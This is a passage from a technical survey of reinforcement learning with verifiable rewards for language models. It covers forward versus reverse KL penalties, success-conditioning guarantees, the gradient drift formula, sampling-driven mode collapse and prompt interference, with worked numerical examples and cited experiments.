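On Bird, reverse and forward KL perform almost equally. The large differences appear on tasks the model didn't train for, so these results are better evidence about forgetting than about variety on the training task. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics, the average pass@$k$ was 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with the reverse-KL penalty and 70.4% with forward KL. The reverse-KL penalty did no harm in this case compared with having no penalty.

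The new method also stops maximizing reward on the mastered prompts, so its lead over GRPO and DAPO is not due to the divergence alone. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all the data, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the base model, but single-response accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the usual explanation of mode collapse. They point out that reverse KL drops parts of a target only when the family of distributions is too restricted to match it. In a flexible family, fully minimizing either direction of KL recovers the whole target. They attribute mode collapse to the target itself, which the reward, the base model and $\beta$ determine together.

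They also separate two uses of forward KL that are easy to confuse. Fitting a policy to $p^*$ by forward KL is one. Maximizing reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(a\|\pi)$ is the other, and its gradient is not in general that of a forward KL to any fixed target. The optimum of this penalized objective is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,a(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a 0/1 reward, all accepted responses have the same denominator, so they keep the base model's odds, exactly as under a reverse-KL penalty. Only the pass rate differs. In the five-response example at $\beta\approx0.455$, it is 0.82 instead of 0.9.

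A forward-KL penalty can't prevent collapse in a restricted family either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers a policy that divides its probability among strategies with different average rewards. If the best strategy's average reward exceeds every other's by at least $\Delta$, and its probability under the base model is $\nu$, the other strategies together keep at most $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$ of the probability. In the earlier example with two methods, this limits the second method to 5% at $\beta=0.01$. A reverse-KL penalty leaves it about 0.005%, and a forward-KL fit to $p^*$ leaves it 47%. Fitting $p^*$ therefore preserves the second method much better than switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL.

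GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for answering either "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favored. They then changed the rewards so that the target gave all good answers equal probability. Many runs produced both answers about equally often, and the change helped under either direction of the KL penalty.

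The experiment shows that a better target can preserve variety even with reverse KL. But the original target can't explain all of the collapse. It keeps the base model's odds, so it would never make "2" the dominant answer, yet a few runs ended with "2" dominant. Those runs must have missed their target, which suggests an optimization gap like the one in Dymetman's unrestricted model.

GX-Chen and colleagues also mean something different by diversity. They want all good answers to be likely, whereas $p^*$ keeps the base model's relative probabilities among good answers, however uneven. A policy that matches $p^*$ exactly could still count as collapsed by their standard.

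Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have mixed results, partly because they use different reference distributions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) penalized divergence from the reference model and found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better, but its reference was a modified version of the current policy, meant to protect unusual tokens.

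The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL preserves old abilities better, because fitting new data with forward KL pulls probability away from what the model knew before. This seems to contradict the SQL results, but the forward-KL targets differ. The targets in fine-tuning on a new task don't include the model's old answers, whereas Li and colleagues' method rehearses the base model's answers.

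The fairest comparison so far is Qu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, which used the same targets for both directions. Forward KL improved pass@$k$ more consistently, but reverse KL usually improved it too. This suggests that the direction matters, but that reverse KL needn't destroy variety when training fits an explicit target.

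## Which guarantees survive an imperfect fit

A policy that matched the success-conditioned distribution on every prompt would always pass, so its pass rate could not be lower than the base model's on any prompt. A network usually only approximates these distributions. A close fit on average still guarantees a high average pass rate, but it guarantees little about any particular prompt.

### What exact conditioning optimizes

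*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success solves a well-defined optimization problem, even though training a model to imitate its own successes looks like a heuristic because it involves no estimate of how good each action is and no policy gradient. The theorem covers any process in which a policy takes a series of actions and then succeeds or fails. For a language model, each action is the next token $v$, and the state $s$ is the prompt with the tokens written so far.

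By the earlier next-token rule, conditioning multiplies the base probability $a(v\mid s)$ by $V(sv)/V(s)$, the ratio of the chances of success after and before the token. Russo defines the action-influence at $s$ as the variance of this ratio under the base model:

$$I(s)=\sum_v a(v\mid s)\Big(\frac{V(sv)}{V(s)}-1\Big)^2.$$

It is zero if every token leaves the same chance of success, and large if the choice of token matters a lot. It is also the chi-squared divergence of the conditioned policy from the base model, where $\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_v Q(v)\big(P(v)/Q(v)-1\big)^2$. If the policy picks only the next token by the conditioned rule and then continues as the base model would, its chance of success is

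$$\sum_v a(v\mid s)\frac{V(sv)^2}{V(s)}=V(s)\,\big(1+I(s)\big).$$

So at every state, the relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal. Following the conditioned rule at all later tokens as well cannot reduce the improvement, so the total relative improvement is at least $I(s)$.

The optimization problem is to find the largest improvement within a limited distance of the current policy, which makes it a trust-region problem. The improvement is a first-order estimate that adds up the gains from changing each token as if the base model still chose all the others. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that successful responses pass through, and its limit is the average action-influence over those states. Russo's proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The estimated improvement is an inner product between the policy's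 relative changes, $\pi/a-1$, and the relative gains, $V(sv)/V(s)-1$. For a fixed amount of change, it is largest when the two are proportional, and conditioning on success makes them equal. TRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, also limit the distance from the current policy, but their users choose the limit, while here the base model and the verifier determine it.

### Why text generation differs from a bandit

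Russo's example of a disappointing result is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. One succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the initial policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.495 and 0.505. The action-influence is $(0.005/0.5)^2=0.0001$, so the success rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better machine would give 0.505, a gain 100 times as large.

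In the bandit, conditioning can change which machine the policy picks, but not that machine's chance of success. When a language model's response is scored by a deterministic verifier, there is no randomness outside the policy, because the policy chooses every token and the response alone determines the outcome. Suppose a response can open with either of two tokens, and the base model succeeds 49.5% of the time after one and 50.5% after the other. Conditioning hardly changes how often the policy picks each opening, just as in the bandit, but it also removes every failing continuation, so the pass rate becomes 1.

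The identity gives the same result if we treat the whole response as a single action. The chance of success is then 1 after an accepted response and 0 after a rejected one, so the action-influence is $(1-A)/A$ and the new pass rate is $A\big(1+(1-A)/A\big)=1$. If we treat each token as an action, the improvement comes in stages. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 after two equally likely openings, the first token's influence is 0.64. Conditioning the first token alone raises the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.82, and conditioning the later tokens raises it to 1.

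Russo calls conditioning conservative because chi-squared divergence grows quickly as a rare action gains probability. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows its probability to rise to about 0.001, while the same limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a)$ allows about 0.095. But "conservative" doesn't describe conditioning on whole responses well. When the pass rate $A$ is one in a million, the limit $(1-A)/A$ is about a million, and conditioning moves all the probability onto responses the base model almost never gives.

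If the verifier is random, as when a language model judge sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same response, success again depends partly on chance. Conditioning on success favors responses that are more likely to be accepted, but it cannot ensure acceptance.

### From imitation loss to pass rate

The results above are for the exact conditioned policy. Russo's Proposition 6.1 covers a fitted policy. Let $\Delta$ be the fitted policy's excess imitation loss, which is its average loss on successful responses minus the lowest possible average loss. Then its success rate differs from the exact conditioned policy's by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$.

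The factor $M$ accounts for distribution shift. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the conditioned policy visits a state to how often that state occurs in the successful data. The paper's main text prints the inverse of this ratio, but the proof requires the version given here. In the bandit-like case, successful data over-represent states reached by luck, which the policy cannot reproduce. For text generation from a single prompt, the conditioned policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the successful data, so $M=1$.

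With several prompts, pooling the successes reintroduces the shift, because easy prompts contribute more of them. $M$ is the average base pass rate divided by the lowest one. For two equally frequent prompts with base pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01, $M$ is about 46. Weighting prompts by their frequency rather than by their number of successes returns $M$ to 1.

With a deterministic verifier, a tighter bound is available. For a single prompt, $\Delta$ is the forward KL from the ideal, which the previous section split into $-\log\mu$ and a nonnegative charge for wrong proportions. Dropping that charge leaves $-\log\mu\le\Delta$, or

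$$\mu\ge e^{-\Delta}.$$

| $\Delta$ | Pass rate guaranteed by Proposition 6.1 with $M=1$ | Pass rate guaranteed by $e^{-\Delta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 0% | 13.5% |

The square root in Proposition 6.1 comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in the probability of any event. The direct bound uses the extra fact that the ideal policy always passes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a similar difference for imitation learning in general. The loss in performance can grow with the square root of the imitation error when the imitated policy's results vary, but almost linearly when they don't.

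A large $\Delta$ does not imply a low pass rate. In Dymetman's bigram experiment, the narrow policy had a forward KL of 6.3, which guarantees a pass rate of at least 0.2%, yet it passed almost every time. The best forward-KL fit was guaranteed at least 36% and passed 39% of the time. The base model's pass rate equals its guaranteed minimum, because its forward KL from the ideal is $-\log A$. A fit is therefore guaranteed to match or beat the base model on a prompt only if $\Delta\le-\log A$. This threshold is tighter on easier prompts, falling from 4.6 at a base pass rate of 0.01 to 0.105 at 0.9.

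The same condition has a simpler form. Since $\log p^*(y)=\log a(y)-\log A$ for accepted responses, the bound becomes

$$\log\mu\ \ge\ \log A+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)}\Big].$$

If training raises the average log-probability of the base model's accepted responses to a prompt, the pass rate on that prompt cannot fall. Given a sample of these responses, one can estimate the average without generating new text. But collecting that sample takes many attempts when the base model almost never succeeds.

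### What the average hides

Training minimizes an average over prompts, so the quantity it controls is the average of $\Delta(x)$. Because $e^{-\Delta}$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\mu(x)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-\Delta(x)}\big]\ \ge\ e^{-\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta(x)]}.$$

Both averages must use the same prompt weights. If the loss pools accepted responses, for example, the bound applies to an average pass rate weighted toward easy prompts.

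Suppose $\Delta$ averages 0.02 over 100 equally weighted prompts. The average pass rate is then at least 98%. If every prompt has $\Delta=0.02$, the policy passes each one at least 98% of the time. But if 99 prompts match their ideals exactly and one has $\Delta=2$, the guaranteed pass rate on that prompt is only 13.5%. Training could have lowered its pass rate from 90% to 13.5% without violating the bound.

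For the same average $\Delta$, the worst case gets worse as the training set grows. If the average is 0.02, at most 2% of the prompts can have a $\Delta$ of 1 or more, but that is 200 prompts in a set of 10,000. A single prompt could even have a $\Delta$ of 200, which would leave essentially no guarantee for that prompt.

A prompt's pass rate can fall even when training finds the best weights. In the earlier example with one shared probability and a 60–40 mix of conflicting prompts, the best forward-KL fit lowers the pass rate on prompt B from 0.5 to 0.4, while the average forward KL improves from 0.693 to 0.673. Russo's guarantee of improvement at every state fails here because the network cannot represent the conditioned policy. The next section describes measured drops on individual prompts in real models.

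Even the average pass rate can fall while the average fit improves. For example, two equally frequent prompts might have base pass rates of 90% and 1%, and a new policy might pass each 30% of the time, with the right proportions among accepted responses. The average forward KL then drops from 2.36 to 1.20, but the average pass rate also drops, from 45.5% to 30%. A better average fit guarantees only that the new average pass rate is above the geometric mean of the base pass rates, which is about 9.5% here.

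Prompts outside the average have no such guarantee. Statistical theory can extend it to new prompts from the same distribution, but only on average and under strong assumptions. Foster and colleagues' bound on the imitation error is proportional to the logarithm of the number of policies in the family, divided by the number of training examples. Their main results assume that the family contains the policy to be imitated. A network with 7.6 billion 16-bit weights can represent up to $2^{122\text{ billion}}$ policies, so the bound would become informative only after about 84 billion accepted responses. For the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained, 10,000 responses would guarantee an average pass rate of about 97%, but only if some setting of its 13 numbers matched the ideal policy on every prompt, which is very unlikely.

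### Repeating the procedure

With a deterministic verifier, samples from the exact success-conditioned distribution always pass, so conditioning it on success again changes nothing. A fitted policy still fails sometimes, so another round can change it. Each new round samples from the latest fitted policy $\pi_k$, keeps the samples the verifier accepts, and fits $\pi_{k+1}$ to them. The target is now $\pi_k$ conditioned on success, rather than the base model conditioned on success.

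The verifier removes the remaining failures from each new target, so the pass rate after any round is at least $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the misfit from that round alone. But each new target copies any wrong proportions among accepted responses, so nothing corrects them. If each fit lowers the odds of one accepted response against another by 20%, ten rounds lower them by almost 90%. After many rounds, the model can therefore have a high pass rate but very little of the base model's variety.

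The earlier inequality also applies between rounds, with $\pi_k$ in place of the base model:

$$\log\mu_{k+1}(x)\ \ge\ \log\mu_k(x)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k^+}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

If the new policy imitates the latest successes at least as well as the old one did, on average over prompts weighted by frequency, the average log pass rate cannot fall. This is an instance of a classical property of expectation–maximization, a statistical method that alternates between inferring missing data and refitting a model. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies the method to time series, shows that approximate sampling weakens this guarantee, because the log-likelihood can fall by as much as the sampling error. If the loss pools all successes instead, the same argument shows that the average pass rate, rather than the average log pass rate, cannot fall. In both cases,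 the pass rate on an individual prompt can still fall. In the 60–40 example, repeated pooling drives prompt B's pass rate toward zero.

Russo left the convergence of repeated conditioning open, and Brun and Sun answered the question for exact updates in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (October 2026). They assume that every policy has a well-defined, finite expected reward, and that the initial policy has a positive expected reward from every nonterminal state. Under these assumptions, repeated conditioning converges to the best performance possible with actions that the initial policy sometimes takes. It can never introduce an action with zero initial probability. For a language model, the practical equivalent of such an action is a response too rare to appear in any sample.

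For a single decision, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The constant is large when the best two actions have nearly equal expected rewards. In Russo's bandit, the bound guarantees a success rate within 0.001 of the best after 346 rounds, though direct calculation shows that 110 are enough. For longer processes, Brun and Sun's rate requires discounting, where a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The number of rounds is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the problem and can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and an initial policy whose best action is worth at least 0.5 in every state, their formula gives $p\approx98$. They note that these are worst-case bounds and that typical problems may converge faster. Standard planning methods such as value iteration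 need only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds.

These rates are of little use for RLVR, because one round is enough with exact updates and a deterministic verifier, and the theorems don't apply to a fitted network. The earlier proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) has the same limitation. It covers an equivalent update but explicitly excludes function approximation, the use of a restricted family such as a network. Štrupl and colleagues note that with such a family, fitting errors would count more in states that the policy visits often and that have high expected reward, which favors easy prompts just as pooling does.

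Mroueh does allow for errors in each round, but for a different update, GRPO with a KL penalty toward a fixed base model. The ideal policy for the next round depends on the previous policy only through its pass rate, so wrong proportions don't carry over into the target. He assumes each round adds at most $\delta_n$ to the total variation distance between the fitted and the exact policy. If these bounds sum to $\delta^*$ and the exact process converges, the final pass rate is within $2\delta^*$ of the exact limit.

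The sum is finite only if the errors shrink quickly. A network that cannot represent its targets may add a similar error every round, and even 0.01 per round makes the bound useless after 50 rounds. In Mroueh's GSM8K experiment, the average distance between measured pass rates and their predicted limits shrank during training and then levelled off, which he attributes to statistical and computational errors. But errors need not always build up. In a linear-regression model of repeated training on verified synthetic data, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) proves an upper bound in which the initial error's contribution shrinks with each generation and the accumulated sampling error stays bounded.

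### One gradient step at a time

Fitting each target only slightly before sampling again leads back to ordinary reinforcement learning. Let $\ell$ be the imitation loss on the current policy's pooled successes and $\bar\mu$ its average pass rate. Russo shows that, at the start of a round,

$$-\nabla\ell=\frac{\nabla\bar\mu}{\bar\mu}.$$

One gradient step on fresh successes is therefore a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a different step size. Further steps on the same data move the policy toward the fixed target set by the old policy's successes, rather than along the gradient of the current pass rate, so they need no correction for the data coming from an older policy.

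With many prompts, the result depends on whether successes are pooled across them. Instead of pooling, MaxRL (Tajwar et al.) follows the gradient of the average log pass rate. For two equally frequent prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01, pooling multiplies both pass-rate gradients by 2.2, while MaxRL multiplies them by 1.1 and 100, respectively.

A small enough step along either nonzero gradient improves the corresponding average, but it can lower the pass rate on a prompt whose own gradient points the other way. In the 60–40 example, raising the shared probability $p$ from 0.5 to $0.5 + \delta$ increases the average pass rate by $0.2\delta$ and lowers prompt B's pass rate by $\delta$, so B's pass rate falls however small the step is.

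## How an update on one prompt changes the others

The best fit describes where training could end. Training proceeds by gradient steps, and each step on one prompt changes weights that the network also uses for other prompts. If the steps are small, one formula gives the resulting change in the probability of any response to any prompt.

### The drift formula

Suppose training moves the weights continuously along the gradient of the average pass rate, an idealization known as gradient flow. By the chain rule, the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes at the rate

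$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\Big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d}\big[\nabla\mu_\theta(x')\big]\Big\rangle .$$

The pass-rate gradient $\nabla\mu_\theta(x')$ is the average of $r(x',y')\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$ over the policy's responses $y'$. The right-hand side therefore consists of inner products between log-probability gradients. These inner products are the tangent kernel,

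$$K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\ \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big\rangle,$$

which measures how far training on one prompt-response pair moves the other. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because their probabilities always add up to 1. The kernel then also averages to zero, so the average of $r$ times $K$ is their covariance:

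$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big(r(x',y'),\,K((x,y),(x',y'))\big)\Big].$$

Li and colleagues credit the fine-tuning version of this decomposition to Ren and Sutherland (2025) and the reinforcement learning version to Tomihari (2026).

For a 0/1 reward, the covariance equals $\mu(1-\mu)$ times the difference between the kernel's average over accepted responses and its average over rejected ones. A response therefore gains probability if, on average over the training prompts, its gradient resembles those of accepted responses more than those of rejected ones. A prompt with a pass rate of 0 or 1 has no effect on any response. GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces $\mu(1-\mu)$ with its square root, and a KL penalty replaces $r$ with $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/a)$.

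The average over $x'$ splits into two parts:

$$d(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}(r,K)\;+\sum_{x'\neq x}d(x')\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}(r,K).$$

The first is the own-prompt part, which exists for any policy. The second is the cross-prompt part, which vanishes if every prompt has its own weights, because gradients for different prompts then have no nonzero coordinates in common. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't follow the formula exactly, because its steps also depend on past gradients. But Li and colleagues point out that Adam keeps separate records for each weight, so separate weights would still isolate the prompts. The next section describes an experiment that uses separate weights as a control.

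The earlier 60–40 example, in which prompt A accepts only "1" and prompt B only "2", illustrates both parts. At $p=0.5$, with the log-odds of "1" as the single weight, the kernel is 0.25 between equal answers and −0.25 between different ones. Training on B changes the log-probability of "2" on prompt B at a rate of $0.4\times0.125=0.05$, and training on A changes it at a rate of $-0.6\times0.125=-0.075$. The net rate is −0.025, so B's pass rate falls even though training on B alone would raise it.

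The cross-prompt part can matter even when prompts are nearly unrelated. With 10,000 equally frequent prompts, the own-prompt part has a weight of 1/10,000, so the other prompts together match it if their covariances average 0.01% of the own-prompt covariance. Positive and negative covariances cancel in this average, so the total effect depends on whether the covariances tend to have the same sign.

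### What a small group of samples favors

The drift formula averages over all possible responses, but real training samples only a few per prompt, often eight. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han et al., 2026) argues that sampling so few makes the policy favor whichever correct answers happen to be sampled. In the paper, responses that share a line of reasoning count as one answer.

With unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which raises the probability of every accepted answer. For a group of $G$ responses in which answer $i$ appears $n_i$ times, Fan and colleagues derive a different target:

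$$\hat\pi(i)=\frac{a(i)}{Z'}\exp\!\Big(\frac{n_i u_i}{\beta G}\Big).$$

Here $u_i$ is the answer's GRPO advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The constant $Z'$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer missing from the group has $n_i=0$, so its probability becomes $a(i)/Z'$ whether it is right or wrong. If $Z'$ is above 1, every missing answer loses probability.

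In the five-response prompt from the first section, the first three responses pass and $\beta\approx0.455$. If a group of four contains the second response twice and the third and fourth once each, then $Z'\approx1.11$, and the probability of the first response drops from 0.10 to 0.09, whereas the tilted distribution would have raised it to 0.18. The odds of the second response against the first rise from 2.2 to 4.1, although the verifier accepts both.

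Fan and colleagues prove the bound

$$Z'\ \ge\ 1+\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\beta\sigma}\,\Delta,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that passed. The gap $\Delta$ is the lowest base probability among the sampled correct answers minus the highest among the sampled wrong ones. They conclude that missing answers lose probability once the model is confident in its correct answers. The example shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since its $\Delta$ is negative.

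The objective in the proof weights the log-probability of each sampled answer, so the exponent in the formula for $\hat\pi$ should also be divided by $\hat\pi(i)$, but the proof omits this factor. The formula is exact for a different objective, in which answer $i$ earns a reward of $n_iu_i/G$.

The main conclusion also holds under the more common objective, which divides each response's probability by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If that policy is the base model, the exponent becomes $n_iu_i/(\beta G\,a(i))$. Since $e^z>1+z$ for any nonzero $z$ and the advantages in a group sum to zero, $Z'$ is above 1 for every group that contains both successes and failures. Answers missing from such a group therefore lose probability regardless of the model's confidence.

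A single gradient step moves the policy only a little toward this target, and an answer that loses probability when it is missing from one group gains when it appears in another. For small steps, these gains and losses roughly average out to the drift formula. They don't cancel completely over a long run, because an answer that happens to be sampled early becomes more probable and so appears more often in later groups.

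Fan and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny classifier. Its inputs are four fixed lists of four numbers that stand for Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it for 500 steps on the Persian input alone and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as labels. In every setting, the classifier eventually gave only one of the two, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse without preventing it, and momentum and adaptive optimizers usually made it worse. Sampling noise may also explain why Qwen2.5-3B, when rewarded for answering "1" or "2", ended up answering "2" in a few runs, although the base model favored "1".

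### How the preference spreads to related prompts

A preference for the sampled answers can spread to other prompts through shared weights, an effect that Fan and colleagues call semantic coupling. Their analysis uses a kernel built from the gradients of logits, the scores that a model has before normalization, and it makes three assumptions:

- Gradients for related prompt-answer pairs never point in opposing directions. Fan and colleagues flip the sign for wrong answers, so this also covers pushes away from mistakes.
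- Moving from the training prompt to a related prompt multiplies every kernel value by the same factor $s$ between 0 and 1.
- Each answer's kernel with itself is larger than its kernel with any other answer.

Suppose for simplicity that every answer has kernel $\lambda$ with itself and a smaller kernel $\rho$ with each other answer. Training on the group tries to shift the logit of sampled answer $i$ by $t_i=n_i|u_i|/(\beta G)$, and $T$ is the sum of these shifts. The theorem then bounds the logit shifts at the related prompt:

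$$\text{missing answer: at most }\frac{s\rho T}{\lambda+(G-1)\rho},\qquad \text{sampled answer: at least } s\,n_i\Big(t_i-\frac{\rho T}{\lambda+(G-1)\rho}\Big).$$

The general version uses the largest and smallest kernel values instead of a single $\lambda$ and $\rho$. When the first bound is below the second, the policy's odds on the related prompt must also shift toward the sampled answers.

The second bound is loose. For an answer that appears once, solving the simplified case directly gives a shift of exactly $s\,t_i$. With eight different answers, equal target shifts, $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, a missing answer gets at most 67% of a sampled answer's shift, so the related prompt comes to favor the sampled answers. The theorem's bounds are too weak to show this, since they guarantee the sampled answer only 33%.

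To test the coupling, Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on the Persian input and tracked its accuracy on the Siamese input. The accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped faster when they made the two inputs more similar. This is good evidence for coupling but not for the spread of a sampling preference, because "Siamese" earns no reward on the Persian input, so the drift formula predicts the same decline with unlimited samples. Larger groups also sped up the decline, whereas one would expect them to slow it if sampling noise were the cause. Fan and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to how their bounds depend on $G$.

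The assumptions were also checked on Qwen3-0.6B. For 1,000 random pairs of GSM8K questions, with eight responses to each question, the inner products of logit gradients averaged 1,467 with a standard deviation of 364. This shows that the logit gradients are consistently aligned, but part of the alignment may come from a shift that raises all of a prompt's logits equally. Such a shift changes no probabilities, and the tangent kernel of log-probabilities removes it.

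Similar meaning doesn't guarantee similar gradients either. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) took a set of difficult problems and had GPT-5 write five new ones for each, all solvable by the same strategy as the original. For the problems that their model never learned, the gradients of the new problems often differed greatly from those of the originals, and training on the new problems did little to improve performance on the originals. The kernel depends on how a particular model computes its answers, so a person's judgment that two problems are related can predict it poorly.

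As a remedy, Fan and colleagues multiply the advantage of each correct response by the number of failures in its group. With each run's best checkpoint, Qwen3-8B's average pass@8 over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.3% under GRPO to 73.8%, and its average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 65.6%. The change gives hard prompts more weight, as MaxRL does, so the gain is better evidence about prompt weights than about sampling noise.

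### Objectives that agree on every prompt but conflict on average

The effect of one prompt on another's pass rate has a simple definition in Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. They take the inner product of two pass-rate gradients,

$$\kappa(x,x')=\langle\nabla\mu_\theta(x),\nabla\mu_\theta(x')\rangle .$$

If $\kappa$ is positive, a small step that raises the pass rate on one prompt also raises it on the other, and the prompts interfere positively. If $\kappa$ is negative, the step lowers the other pass rate, and they interfere negatively. While $K$ describes the effect on a particular response, $\kappa$ describes the effect on a prompt's total probability of success.

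Barakat and colleagues use this definition to explain why training for pass@$k$ can reduce ordinary accuracy. The two goals cannot conflict on a single prompt, because the pass@$k$ gradient is the pass-rate gradient times the earlier weight $w_k=k(1-\mu)^{k-1}$, which is never negative. But the weights differ between prompts, so the two gradients, averaged over prompts, can point in different directions.

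Let $J_k$ be the average pass@$k$, and let $c(x)=\langle\nabla\mu_\theta(x),\nabla J_1\rangle$ measure how well a prompt's gradient agrees with the gradient of average accuracy. Then

$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb{E}_x[w_k(x)\,c(x)]=\mathbb{E}_x[w_k(x)]\,\|\nabla J_1\|^2+\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(w_k(x),c(x)\big).$$

The unweighted average of $c$ is $\|\nabla J_1\|^2$, which cannot be negative. The weighted average becomes negative if $c$ is negative enough on the hard prompts, which get the largest weights. A small step along the pass@$k$ gradient then raises pass@$k$ but lowers accuracy. This cannot happen if no two prompts interfere negatively.

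In the 60–40 example, suppose training has reached $p=0.6$. Raising $p$ improves accuracy because prompt A is more common. For pass@8, however, prompt A has a weight of 0.013 and prompt B a weight of 0.224, so the pass@8 gradient lowers $p$. Moving $p$ to 0.55 raises average pass@8 from 99.3% to 99.6% but reduces accuracy from 52% to 51%. At $p=0.6$, the accuracy and pass@$k$ gradients point in opposite directions for every $k$ of 3 or more.

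Barakat and colleagues first looked for this conflict in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. From 2,000 problems in the MATH dataset, they kept only those that a model nearly always or almost never solved. This left 464 easy and 86 hard problems for the Llama model, and 627 easy and 29 hard problems for the Qwen model. For both models, the gradients from easy problems mostly agreed with the average gradient, and those from hard problems mostly disagreed. Applying the pass@$k$ weights changed the average agreement from positive to negative.

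This was a stress test rather than a typical training run. It left out problems of intermediate difficulty and used gradients from only the final hidden layer. The weights differed by a factor of more than $10^{28}$, so the easy problems had practically no influence on the pass@$k$ gradient.

A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximize pass@8, using adapters instead of full training. Each of five runs used 2,000 MATH problems, and the evaluation used 32 responses to each of 500 other problems. The table shows the averages, and its last column shows the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

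| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The changes are small but consistent across runs, and the cosine turns negative as accuracy falls. Noise is unlikely to explain the negative values, because Barakat and colleagues estimated both gradients from the same responses, which should make the estimates more alike. The experiment covers only one small model and one value of $k$, but it is the most direct evidence here that negative interference affects the result of training.

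### The base model's solutions become less likely

Ordinary RLVR, which maximizes pass@1, can cause the opposite problem. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.2 models with GRPO on about 40,000 math problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks kept improving, but average pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and continued to decline. At the largest sampling budgets, the trained model did worse than its base model in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

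To study the cause, Nguyen and colleagues had the base model write four responses to each training prompt, then tracked how each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones. A single update uses only a small share of the prompts, so nearly all of this change must come through shared weights. The updates lowered these log-probabilities by increasing amounts as training went on, which they call negative interference.

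This measure is closely related to the success-conditioned distribution $p^*$, because the forward KL from $p^*$ grows when the average log-probability of the base model's accepted responses falls. These models were therefore moving away from $p^*$ on their training prompts while their benchmark accuracy improved.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the outcome as winner-take-all. Training improved performance on problems that the base model already solved with high probability, but tended to worsen it on problems whose correct solutions had low probability. For example, Qwen2.5-Math sometimes solves problems by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped writing code. On the Minerva benchmark, code had been the more accurate style, and performance fell on the problems where the model had used it.

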